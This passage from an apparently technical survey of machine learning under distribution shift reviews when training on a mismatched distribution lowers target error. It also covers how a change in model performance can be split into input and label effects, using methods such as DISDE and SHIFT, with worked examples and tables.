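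The measure gives an upper bound on target error, but like other distances it doesn't show whether error rises or falls. In the two-group example, when β is zero and the groups are far enough apart that each is matched with itself, the measure is 0.20 for target 1, where error falls by 20 points, and 0.15 for target 4, where error rises by 15 points.

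## When training on a different distribution beats training on the target

The conditions so far concern one model and two distributions. A developer who is still choosing training data needs to know which training distribution gives the lowest error on a fixed target. Researchers call it positive distribution shift when training on examples from another distribution gives lower target error than training on the same number of examples from the target.

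### Spreading out the training inputs

González and Abu-Mostafa (2015) gave an early demonstration in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*. They claimed that the advantage does not depend on which function the model has to learn. An advantage that did depend on the function would be unsurprising. For example, a developer who knows that the boundary between two classes lies near x = 0.3 can learn more from inputs near 0.3, and active learning methods use the labels collected so far to choose inputs in this way. González and Abu-Mostafa instead chose their training distributions without looking at any labels and averaged the results over many functions.

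The simulations in Gonzalez's (2015) thesis used inputs between −1 and 1 and 31 input distributions, including uniform, bell-shaped and two-peaked ones. Each pairing of a training and a test distribution involved 1,000 randomly generated classification rules and 100 training sets of 100 examples. In 14% of the pairings, mismatched training data outperformed data from the test distribution in most runs. Some of these results may be near-ties, because several of the 31 distributions are almost uniform, and either of two such similar distributions would do better in about half the runs by chance.

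The results for regression, where the model predicts a number, are more convincing. Training on mismatched data gave better results than training on matched data in 30% of the pairings with 100 training examples, 21% with 500 and 20% with 3,000, so the effect is not confined to small samples. In some of the pairings with 500 examples, mismatched data did better in almost every run.

Training on a different distribution helped most clearly when the test inputs clustered tightly around one or two points. The earlier formula for linear regression shows how this can happen. The error in each direction is proportional to the variance of the target inputs divided by that of the training inputs, so when a model fits a straight line, training inputs with four times the target's variance give a quarter of the error that target inputs would give. This is because widely spaced points determine the slope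 of a line more precisely than close ones. But if the relation curves over the wider range, the spread-out inputs can pull the line away from the correct values at the target inputs, as in the earlier example of a line fitted to y = x².

Gonzalez calls the best training distribution for a given target its "dual distribution" and proposes reweighting training data toward the dual instead of the target.

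### Dividing a limited budget

In *Shift is Good*, Medvedev and colleagues describe a gain that arises even when all examples are equally informative. For example, a student has 100 hours to study for an exam with 90% of its questions on European history and 10% on Chinese history. After n hours on either topic, the student gets 1/n of its questions wrong. The table shows how much each topic contributes to the total error.

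| Hours on European history | Hours on Chinese history | Error from European questions | Error from Chinese questions | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 75 | 25 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Dividing study time in the exam's proportions gives 2.0% error, while a 75/25 split gives 1.6%. With the 75/25 split, 80 hours of study would be enough to reach 2.0%.

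The reason is diminishing returns. After 90 hours on European history, one more hour lowers the total error by about 0.01 percentage points. After ten hours on Chinese history, one more hour lowers it by about 0.1 points, even though Chinese questions are much rarer. Moving time to Chinese history reduces the total error until an extra hour on either topic lowers the error equally, which happens at a 75/25 split.

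The general rule follows from the same argument. Suppose topic k makes up a share p_k of the target and a share q_k of the N training examples, and its error is A/(q_k N)^α. The total error is then

Σ p_k A / (q_k N)^α.

At the best split, one more example must lower this total by the same amount whichever topic it comes from. Differentiating shows that the amount is proportional to p_k / q_k^(1+α). Setting it equal across topics gives

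q_k ∝ p_k^(1/(1+α)).

In the exam, α = 1, so the best training shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 3 to 1. The exponent 1/(1+α) is always below 1, so the best training shares are more equal than the target shares but keep the same order. If some topics are harder than others and each has its own constant A_k, p_k A_k replaces p_k, and harder topics get more examples.

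The student doesn't need to know the exam's exact proportions. A student who wrongly expected 80% of questions to be on European history would choose a 67/33 split and still have only 1.65% error.

Medvedev and colleagues argue that positive shift is the norm for mixtures like this one, because matching the target's proportions is optimal only if an extra example happens to help equally in every topic. But the gain can be small. When α = 1/2, the best split, 81/19, lowers the error only from 12.65% to 12.29%. As α approaches zero, the best split approaches the target's proportions. The gain can be larger when there are many rare topics. For one common topic and 99 equally rare ones, with α = 0.28, Medvedev and colleagues calculate that the best split can reduce the number of examples needed by up to about a quarter.

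### How the budget changes the best split

Under the formula A/n^α, the best shares are the same for any budget. The formula also makes the error infinite for a topic with no examples, so every topic gets a share. Real error rates cannot exceed 100%, so the best shares are different when there are few examples.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, studies a learner that masters a situation the first time it meets it and knows nothing about situations it has not met. If situation k has frequency p_k in use and a share π_k of the training distribution, the chance that D training examples all miss it is (1 − π_k)^D. The probability that the learner has mastered the next situation it meets in use is therefore

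L = 1 − Σ p_k (1 − π_k)^D.

Novikov's example has four situations, with frequencies of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%.

| Training examples | L when copying the target | L with equal shares | L with the best shares | Best shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.438 | 0.613 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0%, 0% |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.763 | 0.842 | 43%, 35%, 22%, 0% |
| 20 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 29%, 27%, 24%, 20% |

Matching the target distribution works better than giving every situation an equal share when there are two examples, but worse when there are twenty. By the same formula, the switch happens at nine examples. However, matching the target is never the best option in the table. With two examples, the best training distribution concentrates on common situations even more than the target does, and with twenty it is close to uniform.

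An extra example of situation k helps only if the situation comes up in use and the other D − 1 examples have all missed it, so its value is proportional to p_k (1 − π_k)^(D−1). With two examples and the best shares, this product is about 0.19 for each of the two common situations. It is at most 0.15 for the third and 0.05 for the fourth, so the best shares give no examples to either. With twenty examples, the training set almost certainly includes the common situations already, and further examples of them add nothing.

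Novikov points out that leaving out rare situations contradicts the common advice to include at least a few examples of every class. The conclusion depends on weighting each situation by its frequency. If the rare situation is a dangerous disease, a model that has never seen a case of it could be unacceptable despite its high average performance. Novikov also notes that a learner that forgets needs regular repetition of rare situations, so leaving them out is no longer optimal. The analysis also excludes generalisation by assuming that meeting one situation never helps with another, whereas real training data are useful mainly because it does.

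### Making a hard problem easier to compute

In the exam and in Novikov's example, the shift helps the model learn more from a limited number of examples. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* deals with problems where examples are plentiful but finding the right rule takes too much computation. Medvedev and colleagues argue that reducing that computation is, in practice, the main benefit of well-chosen training data.

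Their leading example is the parity function. The input is a string of bits, some of which are relevant. The label is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find out which bits are relevant.

Suppose 25 of 50 bits are relevant and every bit is a fair coin toss. Knowing even 24 of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the label, because the remaining bit is equally likely to make the number of ones odd or even. A nearly correct guess about which bits are relevant therefore predicts no better than a completely wrong one, so the learner cannot improve its guess step by step. There are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 bits out of 50. A few hundred examples contain enough information to identify the right choice, even if some labels are wrong, but researchers widely conjecture that no method can find it efficiently when the labels are noisy.

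Now suppose that each bit in the training data is 1 only 2% of the time. A typical input contains about one 1. If it contains exactly one, the label is 1 if that bit is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Across the whole training distribution, each relevant bit has a correlation of about 0.11 with the label, and each irrelevant bit has a correlation of zero. With 10,000 examples, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.01, so the learner can easily tell the two groups apart. Once it knows the relevant bits, it can compute the label of any input, including uniformly random ones.

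Medvedev and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn noisy parities for any target distribution from a training set that is half biased and half uniform. They also trained an ordinary two-layer neural network on a parity of 25 bits out of 50, for a million steps with 64 new examples each and up to 5% of the training labels wrong. The network learned the parity only from the half-and-half mixture. Training on uniform inputs alone, which matched the target distribution, failed even with 64 million examples. Training on biased inputs alone did not carry over to the target either, probably because such inputs almost never contain many ones at once.

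They found similar benefits for juntas, functions that depend on only a few of the input bits, and the benefit grew with the total number of bits. Parities and juntas are artificial problems, chosen because their difficulty is well understood. The results show that changing the training distribution can have a very large computational effect, but they don't show how often this happens with photographs or text.

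### Whether the gains only reflect poor learners

Earlier results compare training distributions while keeping the learning method fixed, so a mismatch might help only because it makes up for a weakness in that method. A better method might do just as well with target data. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) raises this objection in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*.

The objection fails in Novikov's example because no method can work out the response to a situation missing from its training data if the right responses to different situations are unrelated. The advantage of equal shares over copying the target at twenty examples therefore doesn't come from a poor learner. But that advantage is only two percentage points, and copying the target does as well with 54 examples as equal shares do with twenty.

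Pérez-Guijarro proves that if one-way functions exist, there are problems that an efficient learner can solve when trained on some other distribution but that no efficient learner can solve when trained on the target. An efficient learner is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

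The construction works roughly as follows for inputs of 100 bits:

1. Take a labelling function with a secret 100-bit key. Anyone who has the key can compute every label quickly, but without it the labels look random.
2. Choose 100 special inputs and change their labels so that the first label equals the first bit of the key, the second label the second bit, and so on.
3. Let the target be uniform over all 2^100 inputs. The special inputs then practically never appear, and an efficient learner trained on the target does hardly better than guessing.
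4. Train on the special inputs only. After about 500 random examples on average, the learner has seen all of them, knows the key and can label any input.

The training data in effect contain the answer. In an earlier version of the proof, the training distribution encodes a description of the function by making an input twice as likely if the corresponding bit of the description is 1. Pérez-Guijarro concedes that this version may look "somewhat artificial" and that the later one relies on some examples being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural examples exist. The theorem also applies only to efficient learners, because with unlimited computing time, a reasonable number of target examples would be enough for these problems.

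Medvedev and colleagues show that if the training distribution is allowed to depend on the function to be learned, a specially built network can learn any function that a reasonably small circuit computes by decoding a description of that function hidden in the input frequencies. They call this a form of "cheating" and prefer definitions in which the training distribution may depend on the type of problem but not on the particular function.

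Noisy parities meet this stricter standard, because the same biased inputs work for every parity. If they are as hard to learn as conjectured, they also answer the objection more naturally than Pérez-Guijarro's construction, though they require a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. The gain still comes from unusually informative inputs that the target almost never produces. For example, when 50-bit strings are drawn uniformly, fewer than one in 20 trillion contains exactly one 1.

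### Mixtures and scaling laws

Developers of large models usually combine several data sources rather than choosing between target data and other data, and they want to know how quickly error will fall as the data grow. Error often falls roughly in proportion to n^(−Γ), where n is the number of examples. This relation is called a scaling law. In the exam, a better split lowers the error at every budget but leaves the exponent Γ unchanged. A larger exponent is more valuable because its advantage keeps growing with n.

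Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, work out when a mixture improves the exponent in linear regression. The target and an auxiliary source share the same true coefficients, but their inputs vary differently. In the k-th direction, target inputs have variance k^(−a) and auxiliary inputs have variance k^(−b). If δ = a − b is positive, the auxiliary inputs vary relatively more in directions where the target inputs hardly vary. With n target examples and m auxiliary ones, the information about the j-th coefficient, measured by its importance for the target, is roughly

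n + m j^δ.

Target data provide most of the information about the first few coefficients, and auxiliary data provide most of it about the later ones. A mixture has a better exponent than either source alone exactly when δ is greater than 1 and the number of auxiliary examples, m, grows more slowly than the number of target examples, n, but faster than a certain lower power of n. That power depends on δ and on how quickly the true coefficients shrink. If there are too few auxiliary examples, they add useful information only about coefficients that matter little at that sample size. If there are at least as many auxiliary examples as target ones, the target examples no longer improve the exponent.

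In one setting that Wu and colleagues simulate, a = 3.2 and b = 1.2, so δ = 2. The theory then requires m to grow faster than about n^0.55. If m = n^0.8, the exponent is 0.77 for the target data alone, 0.80 for the auxiliary data alone and 0.90 for the mixture. A tenfold increase in n cuts the error to about 17%, 16% and 13% of its previous value, respectively. Having more data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because n^0.8 becomes a negligible fraction of n as n grows.

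The same theory predicts a positive distribution shift even without mixing. If each source has n examples and δ is positive, training on the auxiliary source alone gives a better exponent than training on the target alone (1 versus 0.77 in the setting above). This generalizes the straight-line example, in which more varied inputs give better estimates of the coefficients.

Wu and colleagues also trained an 81.5-million-parameter language model from scratch. The target was text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, and the auxiliary data came from six other kinds of text. They varied the target data from about 4 million to 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) and increased the auxiliary data as a power of that amount. With a power of 1.25, loss on StackExchange fell faster for the mixture than for either source alone. Powers of 0.75 and 1.75 did not noticeably improve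 the rate. The auxiliary text contained relatively more of the tokens that were rare on StackExchange, and mixing did not improve the rate when the two sources had very similar token frequencies.

The experiment agrees with the theory only qualitatively. It used a power of 1.25, which in the regression model is too high for the mixture to have a better exponent than both sources. With that power, the largest mixture contained about 50 million tokens, against 20 million for the target data alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of more text. The experiment supports the idea that the relative growth of the sources matters, but it covers one small model and a fivefold range of data.

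### Training agents without noise

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. The environment's transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) ask whether an agent that must act in a noisy environment should also train in one. The title refers to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind.

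In one study, researchers built versions of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout with random noise added to the transition function. The noise occasionally moves the game into a state that the normal rules would not allow. The researchers then tested two agents in the noisy game, one trained there and the other in the original game. On one PacMan layout, the agent trained without noise earned higher rewards at both noise levels tested, with two learning algorithms and two exploration strategies. Each result is an average over 500 agents trained for 1,000 games.

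Bono and colleagues tested 60 variants, some of which changed the behaviour of PacMan's ghosts or the opponent's paddle in Pong. The agent trained on the original game beat the agent trained on the variant in several cases, but not all. The outcome depended on exploration. The original-game agent did as well or better when both agents had tried similar combinations of states and actions during training, but worse when it had missed combinations that the other agent explored.

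This pattern explains the failures of noise-free training better than its successes. It plausibly succeeds because, without noise, the rewards show more clearly which actions are good, so the agent learns more from each game. *Shift is Good* also mentions cleaner data as a possible source of positive shift. The poor-learner objection is stronger here than for noisy parities, because Bono and colleagues used simple standard algorithms, and a method that filtered out the noise might do just as well in the noisy game. Their games are also small enough for the main experiments to store a separate value for every state and action, which is impossible in most practical applications.

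### Resampling that only corrects a mismatch

Changing the training distribution can also help by bringing the training data closer to the target. This is the opposite of positive distribution shift, though the gains can look similar. Selective mixup is an example. Ordinary mixup trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels, while selective mixup blends only certain pairs, such as examples from different classes.

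*Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023) shows that choosing which examples to pair changes the class frequencies. Suppose 78% of examples belong to class A and 22% to class B. If each example is paired with one from the other class, the pairs contain both classes equally. Models trained on the same pairs without blending them often improved just as much. On Waterbirds, the bird pictures described earlier, the best form of selective mixup did no better than the best simple resampling.

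Selective mixup had previously improved performance on all five datasets that Teney and colleagues studied. In each, the test data or the scoring method weighted the classes or groups more equally than the training data did. To test whether the gains depended on this, they used a set of yearbook portraits that a model must classify as male or female. The training data usually come from 1930 to 1970 and the test data from later years, when the classes were more balanced. When they swapped the two periods, the methods that had improved accuracy reduced it.

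Balancing the classes can also increase the mismatch. In another dataset, where the task was to assign research paper titles to 172 categories, resampling to make all categories equally common did very badly because the test frequencies were closer to the original training frequencies than to equal ones. Across training methods, accuracy was higher when the class frequencies in training were closer to those in the test data. None of these comparisons included a model trained on target data, so although they show that a mismatch can be reduced, they don't show that having one can be better than having none.

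### Synthetic training data

Synthetic images also change the training distribution, because a generative model never reproduces the real distribution exactly. Many studies use generators trained on huge outside collections, so any gain may come from those images. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) avoid this problem by training each generator only on the classifier's own training images. They tested four generators and four classifier architectures on six image datasets.

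The table shows test accuracy before and after adding eight synthetic images for every real one. The generator is a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and DermaMNIST contains pictures of skin lesions.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100, real images only | CIFAR-100, with synthetic images | DermaMNIST, real images only | DermaMNIST, with synthetic images |
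|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9% | 65.7% | 74.1% | 69.3% |
| Swin-T | 58.7% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 73.7% |
| ViT | 58.7% | 73.1% | 77.6% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% |

The same type of generator helped on one dataset and hurt on the other. On CIFAR-100, the weakest classifier gained 24 percentage points and the strongest gained less than one. Kua and Song point out the gain can't exceed the gap between the original classifier's error and the lowest error its architecture could achieve, so a good classifier has less room to improve. But this limit doesn't determine the actual gain. With a different generator on DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 rose to 82.8% although it was already the most accurate of the four.

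The quality of the synthetic images matters too. Kua and Song derive an upper bound on the classifier's error that grows with the total-variation distance between real and generated images. They can't measure this distance directly, but it is at least as large as the gap between any classifier's error rates on real and generated images. For the generator in the table, this minimum distance is 0.17 on CIFAR-100 and 0.40 on DermaMNIST. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger minimum tended to help less. Part of this relation may be an artefact, because the minimum and the gain are both calculated using the same test errors.

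The large gains on CIFAR-100 fit the poor-learner objection well. The generator was trained only on images the classifier already had, so it could not add information about the target. It could only put that information into a form the classifier used better, helped by the assumptions about images built into its design. Training also ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, so adding eight synthetic images per real one increased the number of training steps about ninefold. Kua and Song obtained most of the largest gains with the same number of steps and no generator when they instead added altered copies of real images, such as cropped or flipped ones.

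## Splitting a performance change between inputs and labels

When a developer applies a trained model to a new population, the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and labels often change together. The developer needs to know how much each contributed to the change in performance, because the remedies differ. Reweighting old data can prepare a model for a new mix of inputs, but it can't teach the model a new relation between inputs and labels.

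### Changing one thing at a time

Let r_P(x) be the model's conditional error at input x when labels follow the source's probabilities, and r_Q(x) its conditional error when they follow the target's. The model stays the same, so r_P and r_Q differ only where the label probabilities do. Adding and subtracting the average of r_P over the target's inputs splits the change in error into two parts:

Q(M) − P(M) = (E_Q[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_Q[r_Q − r_P].

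The bracket is the input part. It changes the inputs from source to target but keeps the source's conditional error. The last term is the label part, which changes the conditional error on the target's inputs. Singh and colleagues use this split, but one can just as well change the labels first:

Q(M) − P(M) = E_P[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_P[r_Q]).

Both label parts average the same quantity, r_Q − r_P, but one averages it over the target's inputs and the other over the source's. The difference between them is an interaction. For inputs that fall into separate regions, it equals

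Σ (change in the region's share) × (change in the region's error).

The interaction is zero if only the inputs or only the labels have shifted, or if error has changed by the same amount for every input. Otherwise it is usually nonzero and is counted in whichever part is calculated second.

The two orders answer different questions, so neither is more correct. Changing the inputs first gives the error the model would have on target inputs if the source relation between inputs and labels still held. A developer can estimate this from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Changing the labels first gives the error on source inputs under the target relation, which takes labelled target data to estimate.

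### Two large parts that sum to zero

Suppose a model's inputs fall into two regions. In the source, 80% of inputs are in region 1, where the error is 10%, and 20% are in region 2, where it is 30%. In the target, each region has half of the inputs, and the error is 8% in region 1 and 20% in region 2. The table shows the overall error for each combination of input distribution and conditional errors.

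| | Source errors (10%, 30%) | Target errors (8%, 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source inputs (80%, 20%) | 14% | 10.4% |
| Target inputs (50%, 50%) | 20% | 14% |

The overall error is 14% on both source and target. Changing the inputs first raises it to 20%, and changing the labels then returns it to 14%, so inputs contribute +6 points and labels −6. Changing the labels first lowers it to 10.4%, so labels contribute −3.6 points and inputs +3.6. The interaction is −2.4 points, because error fell most in the region that became more common. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives +4.8 points for inputs and −4.8 for labels.

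An unchanged score therefore doesn't show that nothing has shifted. In this example the shift to harder inputs is large, and only a simultaneous improvement in the labels offsets its effect on the score. If a later shift undid that improvement, the error would rise to 20% with no further change in the inputs. Even if both parts were zero, there could still be a shift, because gains and losses can also cancel within each part.

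Researchers often report each part as a share of the total drop. These shares are undefined when the total is zero and hard to interpret when it is small. If the target error in region 2 were 21% instead of 20%, the overall error would rise by half a percentage point. Inputs would account for 1,200% of the rise and labels for −1,100%. Taking the two changes in the other order would give 780% and −680%.

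The order can matter even when the total is not small. Suppose the target errors are 15% in region 1 and 20% in region 2, so that the overall error rises by 3.5 points. If the input change is counted first, it contributes +6 points and the label change contributes −2.5. If the label change is counted first, it contributes +2 points and the input change contributes +1.5. The label change seems to reduce error in the first order and increase it in the second because it raised error in region 1, where most source inputs are, and lowered it in region 2, which is much more common in the target than in the source.

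Some procedures fix the order in advance. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) deals with credit scores that have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. The framework tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model itself. With this order, the rest also includes any interaction, so it may look large partly because borrowers have moved to where the relation between inputs and labels changed most. The procedure also starts from a decline, so it would not be applied in the example with 14% error both times.

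### Comparing labels on shared inputs

Both orders run into trouble if some inputs occur in only one of the two distributions, because neither distribution determines the conditional error for inputs it never produces. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem with a method called DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". It compares the two conditional errors only on a shared distribution S of inputs, whose density is

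s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This density is high for inputs that are common in both the source and the target, and zero for inputs that are absent from either. The change in error then splits into three terms, named in the table for what they measure.

| Term | Formula | What a large value suggests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P] | Hard inputs that the source also contains have become more common | Reweight the source data to resemble the target and retrain |
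| Labels | E_S[r_Q − r_P] | The same inputs now have labels that the model predicts less well | Collect labelled target data, or add a missing input variable |
| New inputs | E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q] | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source | Collect labelled examples of those inputs |

In the example with zero total change, S puts 68% of its weight on region 1 and 32% on region 2. The three terms are +2.3 for familiar inputs, −4.5 for labels and +2.2 for new inputs. The label term lies between the values of −3.6 and −6 given by the two orders because S lies between the source and target mixes.

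Under another definition of S, in which s(x) is proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), the label term becomes −4.3. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions are not very sensitive to the choice of S, but they warn that the division between familiar and new inputs is somewhat arbitrary. The new-inputs term uses the target's labels, so a change in the relation between inputs and labels outside the shared distribution counts as an input effect.

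Nobody can sample from S directly, but one can reweight the data to imitate it:

1. Pool equal numbers of source and target inputs, and train a second classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that input x came from the target.
2. Average the model's loss over labelled source cases, weighting each by π(x) and dividing by the sum of the weights. This estimates E_S[r_P].
3. Do the same with labelled target cases, weighting each by 1 − π(x). This estimates E_S[r_Q].
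4. Take the ordinary average loss on source and on target, and subtract neighbouring values in the sequence E_P[r_P], E_S[r_P], E_S[r_Q], E_Q[r_Q].

Cases from either sample count most when they resemble cases from the other. If the samples differ in size, the developer can adjust π with the correction for class frequencies described earlier. Cai and colleagues prove that, under smoothness and overlap conditions, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so the developer can get standard errors by repeatedly resampling the data.

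The method needs some labelled target cases, though fewer than it would take to train a new model. It applies only to losses that are averages over cases, so it can't be used for measures such as the error of the worst subgroup. It also fails if source and target have no inputs in common.

One can replace the inputs in these formulas with any other variable computed from the data, such as a neural network's internal features. Replacing them with the label separates the effect of class frequencies from the effect of changes in recall.

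### What the method found in known shifts

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose causes they largely knew. The table gives the three terms in percentage points of accuracy lost. All standard errors are below 1.3 points.

| Source and target | Familiar inputs | Labels | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, people up to 25 only to general population | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
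| Employment, too many people up to 25 to general population | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, standard network | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, network trained to align features | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the West Virginia case, the model predicted from census data whether a person had a job. Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of its inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people whose other inputs were the same had different chances of employment in the two states. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, and DISDE attributed about three-quarters of the loss to labels. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data alone was enough to raise accuracy in Maryland to 70%, because the "concept shift" was a change in the distribution of a missing input.

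The model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost over 17 points in the general population, nearly all of it in the new-inputs term. Training on more people of all ages raised target accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the milder version, the training data included too few older people, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Reweighting would not have been the clear choice from the table of remedies, since the new-inputs term was more than twice as large as the familiar-inputs term. A large new-inputs term can come from inputs that are merely uncommon in the source, and reweighting may then be enough.

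In the satellite case, a network classifies land use. Its training images date from before 2013 and its target images from 2016 or later. Cai and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained by DANN, a method that makes source and target images hard to tell apart by the network's internal features. They applied DISDE to these features rather than to the raw images.

DANN cut the two input terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, as it was designed to do. But the label term rose from zero to 5.3, and target accuracy was no better than the standard network's. Under DANN, images with similar features had different labels in the two periods. The images and their labels were the same for both networks, so the split between inputs and labels depends on how a model represents its inputs, not only on what has changed in the world.

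### How often labels explain the drop in tabular data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, the study of five tabular datasets mentioned at the start, used DISDE to find out which kind of shift causes real drops in accuracy. For each of 169 source-target pairs of states, cities or years, the study trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and split its loss of accuracy between inputs and labels. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, labels accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% and for over 60% of it in 70.2%.

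The table shows seven pairs the authors selected to cover a range of shifts. The last column gives the R² between source and target accuracy, based on 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. An R² of 1 means that source accuracy predicts target accuracy perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict it.

| Prediction task | Source to target | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to labels | R² |
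|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address as a year ago | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of a road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
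| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The authors created the last shift by resampling because they found few natural shifts in which inputs dominated. Source accuracy predicts target accuracy best in the two rows where inputs explain most of the drop. That fits their claim that accuracy on the line fails when the relation between inputs and labels changes. But R² does not fall steadily as the label share grows. It is higher for the taxi pair, where labels explain the whole drop, than for the accident pair, where they explain 60% of it.

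The authors suggest that missing variables are the main reason for concept shift in tabular data. A photograph usually contains the information needed to label it, whereas a row of census data leaves out much that affects a person's income. They found that label probabilities differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Suspecting that language mattered, they added each person's English proficiency to the inputs, and XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%. Adding the same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota.

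The 87.2% figure is good evidence of where large drops come from in these datasets, but not of how common concept shift is overall. The 8-point filter removes every pair where accuracy held steady or improved, including any where a large label effect cancelled a large input effect. The pairs also overlap heavily, since 150 of the 169 come from three US census tasks, each with a single source state and 50 targets.

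The choice of pairs matters too. Researchers often train a model on the largest demographic group in a dataset and test it on the smallest. When this was done on several popular datasets, regret was low. The relation between inputs and labels seems to be similar in those groups, so a benchmark built on them would make concept shift look rare.

Later work by overlapping teams agrees with the original finding. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the same study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that concept shift is the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies DISDE to all 7,650 ordered pairs of 51 states in three census tasks. It also concludes that labels explain most of the loss, but it plots only the 500 pairs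 per task with the largest label effects, a selection that favours this conclusion.

Zeng and colleagues provide a check on whether the label term is meaningful in practice. If the term measures a changed relation between inputs and labels, a few labelled target cases should help most where it is large. They trained a network on the source, then continued its training with 32 labelled target cases. For predicting public insurance, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the largest label terms, compared with 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs.

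*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) instead links the loss of performance to changes in class frequencies. The two readings are compatible, because a label shift normally changes P(Y | X) as well. In the first pneumonia table, the label shift raises the error of the rule "shadow means pneumonia" from 8% to 14%. DISDE would assign +7.9 points of this 6-point rise to labels and −1.9 to inputs, so the drop in performance would look like concept shift even though pneumonia still produces the same X-rays. If the label took the place of the input, DISDE would assign all 6 points to class frequencies.

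Class frequencies differed greatly in some of the census pairs. About 41% of the Californians in the income data earned more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. Label shift may therefore have caused at least part of some drops that the tabular study attributes to concept shift. A developer could reduce that part by correcting the model's probabilities for the new class frequencies.

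### Testing for harm in subgroups

A split of the average can still hide harm, because each part is itself an average. In the example where error rose from 10% to 15% in region 1 and fell from 30% to 20% in region 2, the label part, computed on the target's inputs, is −2.5 points, even though the new labels raise error by 5 points for half of the target population.

Singh and colleagues designed a procedure called SHIFT to detect such cases. The user first chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance τ, so that the procedure ignores small groups and small changes. SHIFT then tests two hypotheses about every large enough subgroup A:

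- E_Q[r_P | A] − E_P[r_P | A] ≤ τ, meaning that no subgroup suffers too much from the change in inputs
- E_Q[r_Q − r_P | A] ≤ τ, meaning that no subgroup suffers too much from the change in labels.

There are too many possible subgroups to test one by one, so SHIFT divides the data in two. On one half, it estimates the conditional errors and picks a candidate subgroup. For the label test, the candidate is every input where the estimated rise in error exceeds τ. On the other half, it tests whether the average rise within that subgroup exceeds τ. It uses separate data because a subgroup chosen for its large rise in error would tend to show a large rise in the same data by chance alone.

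With a tolerance of 2 points and enough data, the label test would detect the harm in region 1. In the example with 14% error both times, the label test would find nothing, since error falls in both regions, but the input test would flag the whole population because the input part is +6. SHIFT tests the two parts separately, and one may offset the other, so a flag doesn't always mean that a subgroup's error has risen.

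If SHIFT rejects either hypothesis, it looks for an explanation. It takes a small set of variables, such as a patient's age and sex, and calculates how error would have changed in each subgroup if the shift had involved only those variables. It then tests whether any subgroup's actual change in error exceeds the calculated change by more than τ. If the test finds no such subgroup, SHIFT lists the variables as a possible explanation. With little data the test may fail to reject a poor explanation, so the listed variables need further investigation before they can be considered causes.

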